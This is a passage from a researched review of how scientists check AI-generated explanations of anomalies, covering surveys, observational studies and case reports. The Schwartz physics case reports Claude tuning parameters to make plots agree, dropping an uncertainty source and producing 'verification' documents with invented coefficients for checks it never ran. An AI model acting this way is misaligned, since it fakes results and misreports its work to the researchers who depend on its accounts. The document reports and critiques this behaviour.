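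That isn't necessarily careless, since a researcher who wants thicker lines on a plot only needs to look at the plot. Debugging is more like explaining an anomaly. Of the 88 debugging accounts, 57 mentioned running the code, typically to see whether the error had gone, and 31 of those mentioned no other check. If the error disappears, the change had some effect, but it may have suppressed the message without repairing the fault. People doing mathematical or scientific computing were more thorough, and only 7 of their 59 accounts mentioned running the code as the sole check.

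While reviewing a paper, one respondent spotted a substantive error but thought it hopeless to look for the source in about 2,000 lines of the authors' code. The respondent asked ChatGPT, which found it at once. The respondent already knew what the fault had to account for, and so could check the answer by reading the lines ChatGPT had picked out, which is far easier than searching for them.

Respondents also rated their confidence in their own ability to judge the AI's output. These ratings had no detectable relation to which checks they reported, or how many, but rose with confidence in the AI tool (a correlation of 0.33) and in doing the task alone (0.30). A colleague's certainty that the AI's code is right may therefore reflect her opinion of the tool more than how she tested the code.

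These survey answers are recollections, often only a sentence or two long. A respondent who wrote "I ran it" may also have compared the output with what she expected, and others may have overstated how careful they were. Most respondents were using tools that could not run code. An agent can run its own code and write its own tests, which leaves the researcher to judge whether the tests were good enough.

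### Watching analysts look for errors

In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) observed 22 employees of a large software company, who thought aloud as they checked analyses written by OpenAI's Code Interpreter. All had experience of data analysis, though nearly half were program managers and the data concerned everyday subjects such as flights and films. The participants could see the AI's explanation, its code, and tables of the data at each stage. They carried out 52 reviews, 39 of them of analyses that contained an error.

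In 41 of the reviews, analysts began by reading the AI's explanation or code to see what it had done. Many checked whether the data made sense only after something looked wrong. For example, one analyst noticed that a list of top-rated Nivea products did not account for the brand "Nivea Men", and then filtered the original table to investigate. This was only a tendency, since analysts focused on the data next in 17 of the 31 cases where they had noticed a problem but not yet settled it.

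An analyst who starts from the AI's account may absorb its mistake. One task was to find how many different products bought in November were later returned, but the AI counted units instead. An analyst went through the original data by hand, but relied on the AI's explanation and code to work out what answer to expect. The two figures matched because both came from the same misreading of the question, and the analyst approved the AI's answer.

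Analysts raised no concern during 18 of the 52 reviews, although only 13 of the analyses were free of error, so they must have reviewed at least five faulty analyses without noting a problem during the review. They were probably more alert than usual, because Gu and colleagues had warned them that the AI might be wrong and had first given them a practice task that contained an error. But they were also working with unfamiliar data and could not ask the AI follow-up questions. A physicist who has spent years with one detector might recognise an impossible value at once.

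### Students and a machine that looks for surprises

In the spring of 2026, students at the University of Washington used AutoDiscovery, an agent that the research institute Ai2 designed to find unexpected results. It proposes hypotheses about a data set, tests them, and ranks the results by how far the data departed from what its model had predicted. Twenty-five teams proposed projects, ten went ahead for several weeks, and Ai2's *Teaching future scientists to interrogate AI tools for scientific discovery* (2026) describes four of them.

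One group of students studied the ageing of lithium-ion batteries. AutoDiscovery found a correlation suggesting that the periodic tests used to check a battery's health may cause some of the ageing that engineers measure. The students recognised that a correlation could not establish this. Engineers might, for instance, have tested some batteries more often because they were already failing. An experiment that gave identical batteries different numbers of tests could settle the question.

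A second group had six million simulations of polymers. Chemists have two standard ways of estimating the charge on an atom. According to a decades-old rule, the two estimates differ most for atoms that attract electrons strongly, such as oxygen. The polymers seemed to break this rule. The students went back to the paper that first documented the pattern and found no published explanation for the exception. The exception is therefore an open question, though a fault in the simulations could still be the cause.

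The third group wanted to know where to insert a light-sensitive segment into a protein so that light would switch the protein on. AutoDiscovery suggested that the successful insertions were anchored at a few strong points rather than many weak ones. The pattern held for every design the group had tested in the laboratory, and it matched an established principle of how proteins bind. The laboratory results are better support than the match with the principle, because an agent may give a textbook answer whether or not the data support it, as Zhang and Li showed with altered data sets.

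AutoDiscovery produced no hypotheses worth pursuing from the fourth group's data on 24,000 simulated nuclear reactors, and about half of its hypotheses were illogical. The students blamed the synthetic data, because the system rates how surprising a result is by comparing it with real-world measurements. When given real measurements, it produced about 15 leads that might be worth following. This supports the students' explanation, although the two data sets probably differed in other ways too.

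The students treated the agent's findings as suggestions and looked for evidence elsewhere, the approach that follows from Duede's argument about discovery. But their instructors had designed the exercise for that purpose, and Ai2, which made the tool, chose which projects to describe. The projects show that students can question an AI's findings when assigned to do so, though a doctoral student with a deadline may behave differently.

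### Tools that nobody in the group has checked

Experienced researchers sometimes adopt an AI tool without checking how it was validated. In *Healthy skepticism in AI* (Marai, Baaden and colleagues, 2026), five data visualisation specialists describe what they have seen in their own work. In 2024 Marai's group began using bin2cell, a deep-learning tool that identifies individual cells in biological data, and did not look into how it had been validated. Marai and colleagues write that they trust it, arguably, because it does something they need and does it reasonably well.

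Other people have treated the group's tools in the same way. Several organisations wanted to use its program for finding regions of interest in microscope images months before the group had finished validating it. Clinicians trusted predictions from another of its systems even when the developers knew the predictions were wrong. To explain a prediction, that system could display the most similar earlier patients. The people who had helped build the system liked this feature, but wider audiences neither used it nor saw its value.

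This testimony comes from a few people recalling past cases, and they were arguing for more research on over-reliance. It is still useful because few scientists volunteer that they haven't checked a tool. It also reveals a gap in studies of how researchers check an AI's answers, which can miss the tools researchers don't think to check. For example, a biologist may carefully examine a chatbot's explanation of an odd tissue sample but never wonder whether another program outlined the cells correctly.

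### What researchers say about trust

In a 2024 survey that O'Brien and colleagues cite, 43 per cent of more than 6,000 researchers at two large German research organisations reported using AI to write code. The publisher Elsevier surveyed more than 3,200 researchers in 113 countries in 2025. *Researchers have their say on what research integrity means* (Ian Evans, 2026) reports that only 22 per cent of them said AI tools were trustworthy, compared with 74 per cent for peer-reviewed research. When asked what would increase their trust, 59 per cent chose automatic citation of references and 49 per cent chose regular expert review of the AI's output.

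Wiley surveyed 2,430 researchers in August 2025. According to its press release *AI Adoption Jumps to 84% Among Researchers* (2025), the share using AI rose from 57 to 84 per cent in a year, while the share worried about "potential inaccuracies and hallucinations" rose from 51 to 64 per cent. Wiley attributes the added caution to experience, which is plausible, but some of the change may come from differences in who answered. The first survey covered nearly 5,000 researchers, according to The Decoder's *Scientists see potential in AI, but hesitate to embrace it, survey finds*, so at least half of them cannot have taken part in the second.

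The two publishers' surveys suggest that many researchers rely on tools they would not call trustworthy, which makes sense when they can test the output. But the answers depend on how the question is worded. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of an AI system for literature reviews, asked people how far they trusted its summaries and reports "without additional human checking". The average answer was 3.02 on a scale from 1 to 5. Among the 40 respondents who identified as researchers, 30 per cent chose 4 or 5. That is surprisingly high for unchecked output, although the respondents were rating only one system.

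How much people say they trust AI may not predict whether they say they check its answers. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users, most of them students. About 37 per cent agreed that they generally trusted the chatbot's answers, and 67 per cent agreed that they double-checked information before acting on it. The correlation between the two was 0.01, although Pyae measured each attitude with a single question and could have missed a weak link. By contrast, O'Brien and colleagues cite a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which people with more confidence in generative AI applied less critical scrutiny to its output. The results may differ because the knowledge workers rated their confidence for a specific task, whereas Pyae asked about trust in general. A laboratory that wants to know whether its members check AI explanations would learn little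 from asking whether they trust AI.

### Interviews and records of use

Interviews give a better idea of what researchers worry about. *Making Sense of Animal-to-Human Drug Development Evidence* (2026) reports that people who assess drug research had come across invented publications, incorrect citations and inaccurate summaries in AI output. Several checked the output against the original papers or other tools. One had stopped using AI to find literature, while another had largely replaced manual searching with it. Participants found summaries hard to check when the tool did not link its claims to passages in the sources. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (2026), based on interviews with 17 natural, applied and social scientists, describes similar habits. Some also feared that a tool would retrieve only the studies that supported a favoured hypothesis.

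In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, Gautam, Choi and colleagues (2026) had 15 researchers think aloud while they explored literature with AI. The group included an astrophysicist, a neuroscientist and a climate scientist, but most were doctoral students. The AI's uniformly confident tone made it hard for participants to tell which statements needed the most scrutiny. Kim and colleagues measured the same difficulty when they found that people rated the justifications for right and wrong answers equally highly.

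Almost all these stories of caught errors concern references and summaries. Searching for a paper's title can expose an invented citation but not a false mechanism, so a researcher may have caught many bad citations and still have no idea how often the AI's explanations are wrong.

AI companies hold records of what scientists typed, so studies that use these records don't have to rely on scientists' memories. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists who had joined an OpenAI programme for academic researchers. On average, the scientists followed up on the AI's output after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when the task required more expertise. Follow-ups included requests for clarification or revision as well as checks, so explicit checks were rarer than that.

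The figure is still a poor measure of how much scientists check. Asking the same model to look again may produce the same mistake, and the chat does not show when a scientist repeats a measurement in the laboratory. The team also surveyed 251 of the scientists, and *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026) reports that about 45 per cent of them said the time they spent checking or correcting answers limited the tool's value. This suggests that scientists do a good deal of checking, some of it where OpenAI cannot see it. Software classified the messages to protect privacy, so nobody could read them to see whether the classifications or the AI's answers were right.

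Checking AI output also takes time from other work. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, surveyed more than 600 scientists. The scientists reported that using AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, but also that they spent substantial time verifying its output and had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. If models supply explanations faster than laboratories can test them, researchers have to accept some without a test, drop them, or leave them unresolved. The survey does not show which they choose.

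### Three illusions of understanding

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett considered what might happen if whole fields worked this way. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), they argue that AI tools could lead scientists to produce more while understanding less. They describe three illusions:

- The illusion of explanatory depth, in which scientists believe they understand a phenomenon better than they do because an AI tool can predict or explain it.
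- The illusion of exploratory breadth, in which they believe they are considering every testable hypothesis but are considering only those that AI tools can test.
- The illusion of objectivity, in which they believe that an AI tool has no standpoint, or represents all standpoints, although it reflects its training data and the choices of its developers.

The first illusion has a basis in older psychology, which found that people commonly think they know how a zip or a lock works until someone asks them to explain it step by step. A chemist who has read a fluent account of a solvent reaction may likewise feel that she understands her unexpected peak. She could test her understanding by closing the chat and trying to work out how the peak should change when she changes the solvent. O'Brien and colleagues found that confidence was unrelated to reported checks. One would expect this if the illusion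 were common, but it has other possible causes, including brief answers that left checks out.

The second illusion is a version of the bad-lot problem at the scale of a field. Bisht and colleagues found only about three distinct ideas in ten of a model's hypotheses, but a list of ten possible causes can seem exhaustive. Messeri and Crockett warn that a field could become a monoculture, in which the questions and methods best suited to AI crowd out the others. Researchers in such a field would be less likely to notice an error they all shared.

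Messeri and Crockett argue that these illusions are a risk, but they don't measure how many scientists have them. One could also reply that every powerful instrument draws scientists to the questions it can answer, as the telescope and the gene sequencer did, and that science benefited. Their case is stronger where a tool interprets the data as well as supplying it, because scientists then have fewer independent ways to notice what it leaves out.

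### Whether AI narrows the questions

The best evidence on monocultures comes from *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), by Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu, Yong Li and James Evans. They used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers had used AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations, and became research project leaders more than a year earlier.

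The team measured the range of topics by placing papers on a numerical map, where papers about similar subjects lie close together, and comparing the spread of sets of papers that used AI with the spread of sets that didn't. The range was about 4.6 per cent smaller for the AI papers. Papers that built on the same AI paper also engaged with one another 22 per cent less. Hao and colleagues suggest that AI draws scientists towards subjects that already have plenty of data, so an individual scientist can gain from using AI while the field explores less.

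The 22 per cent figure may matter more for anomalies than the 4.6 per cent figure. A field corrects a wrong explanation when other researchers repeat the work, criticise it and propose other explanations, as ICARUS and LVD did for OPERA's timing. If researchers respond to the same famous result but not to each other, a shared mistake could last longer. This is an inference, because the study measured citations, not how long errors lasted.

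The comparison doesn't prove that AI caused the narrowing. Scientists choose whether to use AI, and those who work on popular, data-rich subjects have more reason to. Most of the papers also predate chatbots that researchers could ask what had gone wrong with an experiment, so the AI in them was largely for prediction and classification. Newer surveys are mixed. Codreanu and colleagues' respondents reported a tilt towards safer questions, but also more insights from other fields. More than two thirds of the scientists in OpenAI's programme used ChatGPT to generate or refine ideas, though Liao told reporters that nobody yet knows how many of those ideas end up in papers.

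The range of topics could also shrink while explanations of the remaining topics improve. Hao and colleagues counted papers, citations and subjects, which don't measure whether a paper's explanation is correct. Their counts also leave out any anomaly that a researcher explained away and never published.

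## Case reports of explanations accepted, corrected and disputed

Unlike surveys and publication counts, a case report can show what became of a particular explanation if the researcher records the anomaly, the model's explanation, the rival explanations still open and the check that decided between them. Four cases from 2025 and 2026 have enough detail for this. The earliest is the closest to a pure anomaly, a laboratory result that nobody had been able to explain.

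### Inflammatory T cells

T cells are white blood cells that specialize when activated, some becoming Th17 cells, which promote inflammation. In 2022 Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory in the United States, studied how glucose affects this process. According to OpenAI's *How GPT‑5 helped immunologist Derya Unutmaz solve a 3-year-old mystery* (2026), his team compared cells given little glucose with cells given deoxyglucose, a similar molecule that interferes with glucose use. The team expected similar results because both treatments limit the cells' energy, but deoxyglucose produced far more Th17 cells. The effect persisted even though the team had washed the drug out after two days and let the cells multiply for two weeks. The team could not explain the difference and shelved the experiment.

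Unutmaz gives his own account in a chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025). He uploaded a figure of the results to GPT-5 Pro and asked for all potential mechanisms and experiments to tell them apart. In his prompt, he said the treatment blocked glycolysis, which cells use to break down glucose for energy. After 17 minutes, GPT-5 Pro replied that a lack of energy was probably not the whole cause, because low glucose had reproduced the effect only weakly.

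The model's explanation relied on a known side effect of deoxyglucose. The drug disrupts N-linked glycosylation, the process by which cells attach chains of sugar to many of their proteins. The receptor for IL-2 needs these chains, and IL-2 is a signal that normally limits how many T cells become Th17 cells. With fewer working receptors, the cells would respond less to IL-2, and more of them would become Th17 cells.

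This was the first of four mechanisms listed in GPT-5 Pro's response, which stated that several could operate together. The suggestions for further tests in the first three rows also came from GPT-5 Pro.

| Proposed mechanism | Would restoring the sugar chains reverse the effect? | A further test |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged receptors weaken the IL-2 signal | Yes | Supply extra IL-2 during activation and see whether the effect shrinks |
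| A shift in energy use leaves lasting marks on how the cells package their DNA | No, if a lack of energy causes the shift | Block glycolysis with a drug that leaves glycosylation alone |
| Th17-type cells already present survive or multiply better than the rest | Yes, if damaged sugar chains hold back the rest | Count dividing and dying cells in the first four days |
| Damaged receptors weaken the signal that activates the T cell | Yes | Measure that signal directly |

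A few weeks after the original experiment, the laboratory had added mannose, a sugar that lets cells rebuild the sugar chains without restoring glycolysis, and the effect largely disappeared. The laboratory therefore had good evidence that sugar chains were involved before it consulted the model, a fact that OpenAI's article omits. GPT-5 Pro recommended the same experiment and correctly predicted its result. Unutmaz acknowledges that the model may have had access to the answer, because his laboratory had included the experiment in a preprint. For this reason, Bubeck and colleagues place the case in a chapter on the rediscovery of known results. According to Unutmaz, the link to IL-2 was the idea his team had not thought of.

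The mannose result is strong evidence against a lack of energy as the main cause, but it is consistent with the other three mechanisms. When the report appeared in November 2025, Unutmaz had not tested the IL-2 signal or tried other drugs that block glycosylation. OpenAI's article of June 2026 describes no such tests. Unutmaz has unpublished measurements showing that deoxyglucose weakens the activating signal, which supports the fourth mechanism, at least in the killer T cells that GPT-5 Pro was discussing at the time. He told OpenAI that the IL-2 account "retrospectively, makes perfect sense". That is a reason to test it, but only a weak reason to prefer it to other explanations that also make sense.

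Unutmaz then asked GPT-5 Pro to predict the outcome of an unpublished experiment. His team had given killer T cells a brief dose of deoxyglucose and engineered them to attack a lymphoma, and the treated cells killed more of the cancer. GPT-5 Pro predicted the improvement. It could not have read the result, but the question was mainly whether killing would rise, fall or stay the same, so a guess had a fair chance of being right. The correct prediction is also weak evidence about IL-2 and Th17 cells, because GPT-5 Pro based it mostly on a fall in two other molecules that restrain killer cells.

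OpenAI's headline says GPT-5 helped to "solve" the mystery, but the article says only that the mechanism is "potentially why" the treatments differed. The article also describes deoxyglucose as interfering with the construction of IL-2, whereas GPT-5 Pro's answer concerned the IL-2 receptor. A laboratory would test the article's version by looking for a shortage of IL-2, and GPT-5 Pro's by looking for faulty receptors. Experiments support the explanation's claim about sugar chains, but its claim about IL-2 remains a plausible hypothesis.

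### A calculation that agreed too well

Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, wanted to find out whether an AI model could carry out a real research calculation under supervision, not to explain an anomaly. In *Vibe physics*, an essay Anthropic published in March 2026, he describes giving Claude Opus 4.5 a problem he was confident he could solve himself. When electrons collide with positrons, particles spray out, and physicists summarise the shape of the spray with a number called the C-parameter. The usual approximations give nonsensical results at a kink in its distribution called the Sudakov shoulder, and Claude's task was to correct the prediction there. Schwartz gave it only written instructions and never edited its files.

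By the end of the third day, Claude had written a 20-page draft. Its theoretical curves matched a standard simulation, and the paper looked professional. When Schwartz read it closely, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots agree instead of looking for the errors that had made them disagree. In a later plot, the uncertainty band should have combined three sources, but Claude had left one out because it made the band too wide, and had then adjusted the curve to look smoother.

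The mismatch between the formula and the simulation was a small anomaly and the best available clue that the formula or the code was wrong. Claude removed the mismatch by adjusting the parameters.

The most serious error was in the equation on which the rest of the paper depended. Physicists call it a factorisation formula, because it splits a prediction into parts that they can calculate separately. In simplified form,

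σ = H(μ) × J(μ) × S(μ)

where H describes the initial high-energy collision, J the narrow jets of particles that emerge from it, and S the low-energy radiation around them. Claude had copied its formula from a different physical system without adapting it, and the part for the jets was wrong. The formula looked natural, and Schwartz needed hours to establish that it was the problem. Once he told Claude to derive the jet part again from first principles, it got the formula right.

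Physicists have routine checks for formulas of this kind. The quantity μ is an energy that the theorist chooses in order to separate the parts. The choice has no physical meaning, so if μ changes, the changes in the three parts must cancel:

d ln H / d ln μ + d ln J / d ln μ + d ln S / d ln μ = 0

Another check is to expand the new formula in powers of the force's strength. The first few terms must match a result that physicists already know from ordinary methods. Schwartz had to tell Claude which checks to make. Claude then did each one in about five minutes, and each exposed mistakes in the equations or the code.

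Claude also reported checks it had not done. When Schwartz asked it to confirm that its formulas expanded correctly, it kept producing "verification" documents with invented coefficients that were not in the paper. He also had GPT and Gemini check the calculations. They caught some errors, but in a few places all three models missed terms he found himself.

Getting the results right took about a week. The final plot looked similar to the faulty one, so a reader could not have told by looking that the earlier one was wrong. *PHYRD* (2026), a collection of test problems based on theoretical physics papers, warns that numerical agreement alone does not establish that an analytical argument is valid. Schwartz's first draft is a good example, since somebody had tuned the agreement.

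Schwartz is enthusiastic about Claude on the whole, which makes his long list of its failures more credible, because he had no obvious reason to exaggerate them. He writes that the project took two weeks instead of the usual year, and he considers the paper a valuable contribution to his field. He also takes full responsibility for the paper's content, as Koskinen thinks someone must. He could do so because he had picked a problem he could have solved without AI, an advantage that researchers lack when they ask a model about something outside their own field.

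### Repeats beside a known enzyme

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that AI agents had noticed something odd in the DNA of viruses while looking for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) states that the company's scientists gave the agents "only high-level direction". The company's technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues), describes a search across 1.9 billion groups of related proteins. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours. They started with nearly 200,000 reverse transcriptases, narrowed these to about 3,500 candidates and then concentrated on 20, according to Science and Technology Daily's *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* (2026).

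One agent found a row of evenly spaced repeats, each about 200 letters long, while reading the raw DNA next to an unusual reverse transcriptase. It compared the sequence with known families, counted the repeats, searched the literature and submitted the find for human review. The literature search addressed the most obvious alternative, that somebody had already described the pattern. Yoon and colleagues point out that a conventional search program sorts sequences by features its designers chose in advance, so it would miss an oddity they hadn't anticipated. The repeats contradicted no prediction, but they count as an anomaly in Cleland and Rimmer's broader sense.

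Human scientists then found in laboratory experiments that during infection the virus produces large amounts of RNA from the repeats in short, separate pieces. This is good evidence that the repeats are real and that the virus uses them, but it does not establish their function.

Yoon and colleagues suggest that the different RNAs direct the enzyme, somewhat as RNA guides the cutting proteins in CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) notes that the comparison rests on the layout of the DNA, not on any demonstrated activity. In the technical report, the researchers acknowledge that they have not shown the enzyme to be active and do not know what the system does for the virus. To test the suggestion, biologists could disable the enzyme or delete the repeats and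 see whether infection changes. They would also have to find out what the short RNAs bind to and what the neighbouring gene does.

Some biologists objected to the word "discovery" for this reason. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026) quotes a widely shared post by one of them, who wrote that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part. The history of CRISPR supports the objection. As Anthropic recalls in its announcement, researchers first noticed CRISPR as an unusual repeat in bacterial DNA. That was in 1987, twenty years before an experiment showed that it protected bacteria against viruses.

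Others disputed that the pattern was new. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, told the New York Times that his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had not published its findings but had been sharing its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), which republished the story. Mestre asked whether later versions of the model had learned from those conversations. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told the New York Times, "Many of us know about these systems."

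Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its molecular biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no published work describing the system. In its announcement, Anthropic acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the enzyme itself. Mestre has since stopped using Claude, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026). Bot Mutiny found no evidence on either side that settles how the agent came to flag the repeats.

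The dispute matters more for what the case shows about AI than for whether the repeats exist. If the agent found the pattern independently of Mestre's team, it can spot anomalies that specialists also think worth years of study. But the model may only have recognised the repeats if it had already learned about them from Mestre.

Yoon and colleagues offer some evidence for the first possibility. The agents' logs show that Claude identified the repeats while reading the DNA itself, and the team traced this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. These findings can be explained without supposing that Claude remembered the pattern, but they don't rule that out, because a model that had learned to find such repeats interesting could have left a very similar log. A better test would run the same search with a model whose training data ended before Mestre's team first mentioned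 the repeats to Claude. An outside audit of the training data could also help.

It is also not entirely clear how much the agents did alone in this case. The search ran without human intervention, but the authors directed the analysis that followed, for which Claude wrote and ran the code. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the system was found "mostly, though not entirely, by Claude".

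### Right answers marked wrong

Experts can also reject a correct answer because it conflicts with their own. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems, with solutions, from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a leading expert about a day or less. The team asked for numerical answers that were simple to grade and hard to guess, then gave the problems to five AI agents. With internet access, GPT-6 Astra solved 49, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 and Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 34.

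Astra's score had initially looked lower because several more of its answers disagreed with the specialists' solutions. Such a disagreement can mean that the agent erred, that the specialist erred, or that the question was ambiguous. Chandra and colleagues re-examined the disputed problems and consulted the specialists, who found subtle errors in their own work. Each corrected solution agreed with Astra's. Two problems did not fully specify their conventions, so the team allowed for the agents' different choices.

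A specialist who corrects a derivation and then gets the agent's number has strong evidence that both the derivation and the number are right, because the answers were hard to guess. The specialists may have known which number to aim for, but they still had to find a real error in their own work to reach it.

But this procedure has its own bias, because the team found these errors by investigating answers that disagreed with the specialists'. If an agent and a specialist had made the same mistake, their answers would have matched and the team would have had no reason to check them. Checking only the disagreements can therefore raise an agent's score but rarely lower it. The effect is probably small here, because two wrong calculations seldom give the same number unless they share a misconception. It could be larger for explanations in words, where a model and an expert are more likely to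 make the same mistake.

The case also changes how researchers should interpret a disagreement. Suppose that specialists' solutions are wrong one time in ten, that the agent's are wrong one time in fifty, and that the errors are independent. When exactly one solution is wrong, it is more than five times as likely to be the specialist's. A researcher who assumes that the answer key is right will then usually be wrong to blame the agent. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) likewise reports that experts found broken evaluations when they regraded physics benchmarks. Zhang and Li had the same problem with their biology benchmark.

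The agents' success does not carry over directly to explaining anomalies. Chandra and colleagues graded only final answers, and a correct result can come with a false mechanism, as it did with Eulig's agents. Chandra and colleagues also ran each agent only once per problem under each set of conditions, so scores might differ somewhat on another run. They think research reaches a concrete calculation with a checkable answer only at a late stage, after somebody has constructed a theory and asked a good question about it. The one problem that Astra failed was closer to explaining an anomaly. The task was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and no agent solved it. But it was hardly a fair test, because the solution involved some play on the wording of the question.

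### How cases reach the public

These reports show what models can do, but not how often models explain anomalies correctly. The reports are subject to selection bias because researchers and companies choose which cases to write up, and they are more likely to choose a striking success than an ordinary failure. Schwartz makes this complaint about systems that are supposed to do research from start to finish. Their successes seem forced to him because developers run hundreds or thousands of trials and then present the best one as interesting.

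The arithmetic is simple. If a model gives a brilliant explanation with probability p each time, the probability of at least one in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model succeeds in 1 per cent of attempts (p = 0.01) and 300 laboratories each try it once (n = 300), the probability of at least one success is about 0.95. A report of that success would be true, but another laboratory would still have only a 1 per cent chance of the same result.

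Readers can correct for selective reporting only if a report includes the failures, or at least the number of attempts. Bubeck and colleagues sometimes include this information. Sébastien Bubeck tested whether GPT-5 could improve a theorem in a recent mathematics paper, and he writes that this was his first attempt and that he tried no other paper. In another chapter, two mathematicians asked GPT-5 to search the literature for solutions to all of the nearly 700 problems listed as open in a database of Paul Erdős's questions, and it found existing solutions to ten. This result is more informative than a single rediscovered proof described on its own, though it sounds less impressive. It does not give a success rate, because most of the problems probably had no published solution to find.

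Selection can also happen within a single case. Alex Lupsasca, a physicist at OpenAI and Vanderbilt University, asked GPT-5 Pro for the symmetries of an equation describing waves around a rotating black hole. He had already worked them out. After five minutes it wrongly replied that there were none of interest. In a new session, Lupsasca gave it an easier version of the problem as a warm-up and then asked again, and it found the right symmetries. He reports both attempts, but he knew to try again because he knew the answer. A physicist who didn't might have accepted the first reply.

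An untested explanation of an anomaly can also pass for a success. In an invented example, 100 laboratories each ask a model to explain an anomaly, and 30 of the explanations are right. The laboratories test half of the right explanations and half of the wrong ones, and drop the 35 that fail. If they announce the other 65 as successes, fewer than half of those are correct. The IL-2 explanation may well be right, but OpenAI called the mystery solved before reporting a test that could have disproved the explanation.

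AI companies stand to gain from such announcements. OpenAI published the T-cell case, and seven of the original report's 14 authors worked for the company. Anthropic published Schwartz's essay and the enzyme report, whose six authors all work there. This doesn't make the reports false, and some of the most useful evidence against the companies' headlines comes from details in their own documents that the headlines omitted. Unutmaz disclosed the preprint, Schwartz described the altered plots, and Yoon and colleagues stated that they had not shown the enzyme to be active.

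Other people also select which cases to report. Journalists look for disputes, so they are more likely to cover a quarrel over priority than an agent that correctly identified a contaminated sample. Mestre has an interest in being recognised as the first to find the repeats. A collection of failures would therefore be no better a guide to how often models are right than a collection of successes.

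Chandra and colleagues avoided much of this bias by assembling a set of problems and reporting how each agent did on all of them. They did not reject problems just because AI could solve them. Most of the team are university physicists, and although one of the two coordinators works at Google DeepMind, a competitor's model scored best. But they accepted only problems with a known solution, so their results provide little evidence of how often a model would be right about an anomaly that nobody has yet explained.

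## Safeguards for human judgement and the evidence for them

Schwartz found the faults in Claude's calculation because he read the draft closely and knew what a correct one should look like. Few laboratories have someone who can do this for every explanation an AI model gives them, so researchers have proposed practices that make errors easier to catch. Physicists have used some of these for decades, but others appeared within the last few months, and there is little or no evidence that they work.

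### Matching the check to the model's role

*Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich, 2026) argues that how closely physicists should check a model depends on what they will do with its output. A poor model may only waste data in one role but produce a false discovery in another.

At a particle collider, for example, a classifier called a jet tagger picks out sprays of particles that probably came from the process under study. If it catches 60 per cent of them, and a better tagger would catch 80 per cent with the same background, the physicists need about 1.8 times as much data to reach the same statistical significance. Any discovery they make is still valid if they know the 60 per cent figure and allow for it.

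The risk is greater when a model supplies the prediction that physicists compare with their data. In an invented example, ordinary processes produce 10,000 events, but a model trained to imitate them predicts 9,500. The experiment records 10,000, an excess of 500. Chance typically shifts the count by about √9,500, or 97, so the excess is more than five standard deviations and looks like a discovery. With four times as much data, the false excess would grow to about ten standard deviations. Grosso and colleagues accept biased models only if physicists correct them against independent data and include the remaining uncertainty in the result.

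A model that only suggests where to look can do little harm if someone tests the suggestion properly. This is close to Duede's argument about discovery, but Grosso and colleagues add the statistical condition that the test must use fresh data or correct for how widely the model searched.

The same distinctions apply outside physics. The chemist's language model only makes suggestions, but the software that subtracts the background from her spectrum helps determine whether there is a peak at all. The software therefore needs the stricter check, although she may never think about it.

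The statistical part of this advice follows from arithmetic, but Grosso and colleagues' review reports no trial of whether laboratories that follow the advice make fewer mistakes. Researchers can also misjudge a model's role. A jet tagger that seemed merely inefficient will bias the result if its performance changes with the number of simultaneous collisions and the physicists' simulation does not reproduce this change.

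### The look-elsewhere effect

A model that searches widely enough will find something odd by chance. Suppose an agent examines 500 independent positions in a spectrum that contains only noise, and flags any reading at least three standard deviations too high. At a single position, the probability p of such a reading is 0.00135. The probability of at least one among N positions is

1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − 0.99865^500 ≈ 0.49

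The agent therefore has about an even chance of finding a false signal in pure noise. If its report mentions only the flagged position, the reading will look like a one-in-740 coincidence. Physicists call this the look-elsewhere effect, and it is one reason they ask for five standard deviations. At that threshold, the probability of a false alarm anywhere in the 500 positions is about 0.00014.

The chemist can correct for the number of tests the agent ran, but only if she knows how many places it searched and how many variations of the analysis it tried. If the agent also tried ten ways of cleaning the data, and each gave independent results, it ran 5,000 tests and a false alarm was almost certain. In practice the variations overlap, so the effective number of tests is smaller and hard to calculate. If the agent's report omits the analyses it dropped, she can't make the correction.

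Her simpler option is to measure again and look only at the flagged position, where another three-sigma reading would occur by chance with a probability of 0.00135. If she can't collect more data, she can set half aside before the search. That reduces sensitivity, because a real effect of five standard deviations in the full data would typically reach only 3.5 in each half. Grosso and colleagues point out that cosmologists have a harder problem because they have only one universe to observe.

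Fresh data from the same apparatus protects against chance but not against a persistent fault. OPERA's neutrinos arrived early in the second run too.

### Blind analysis

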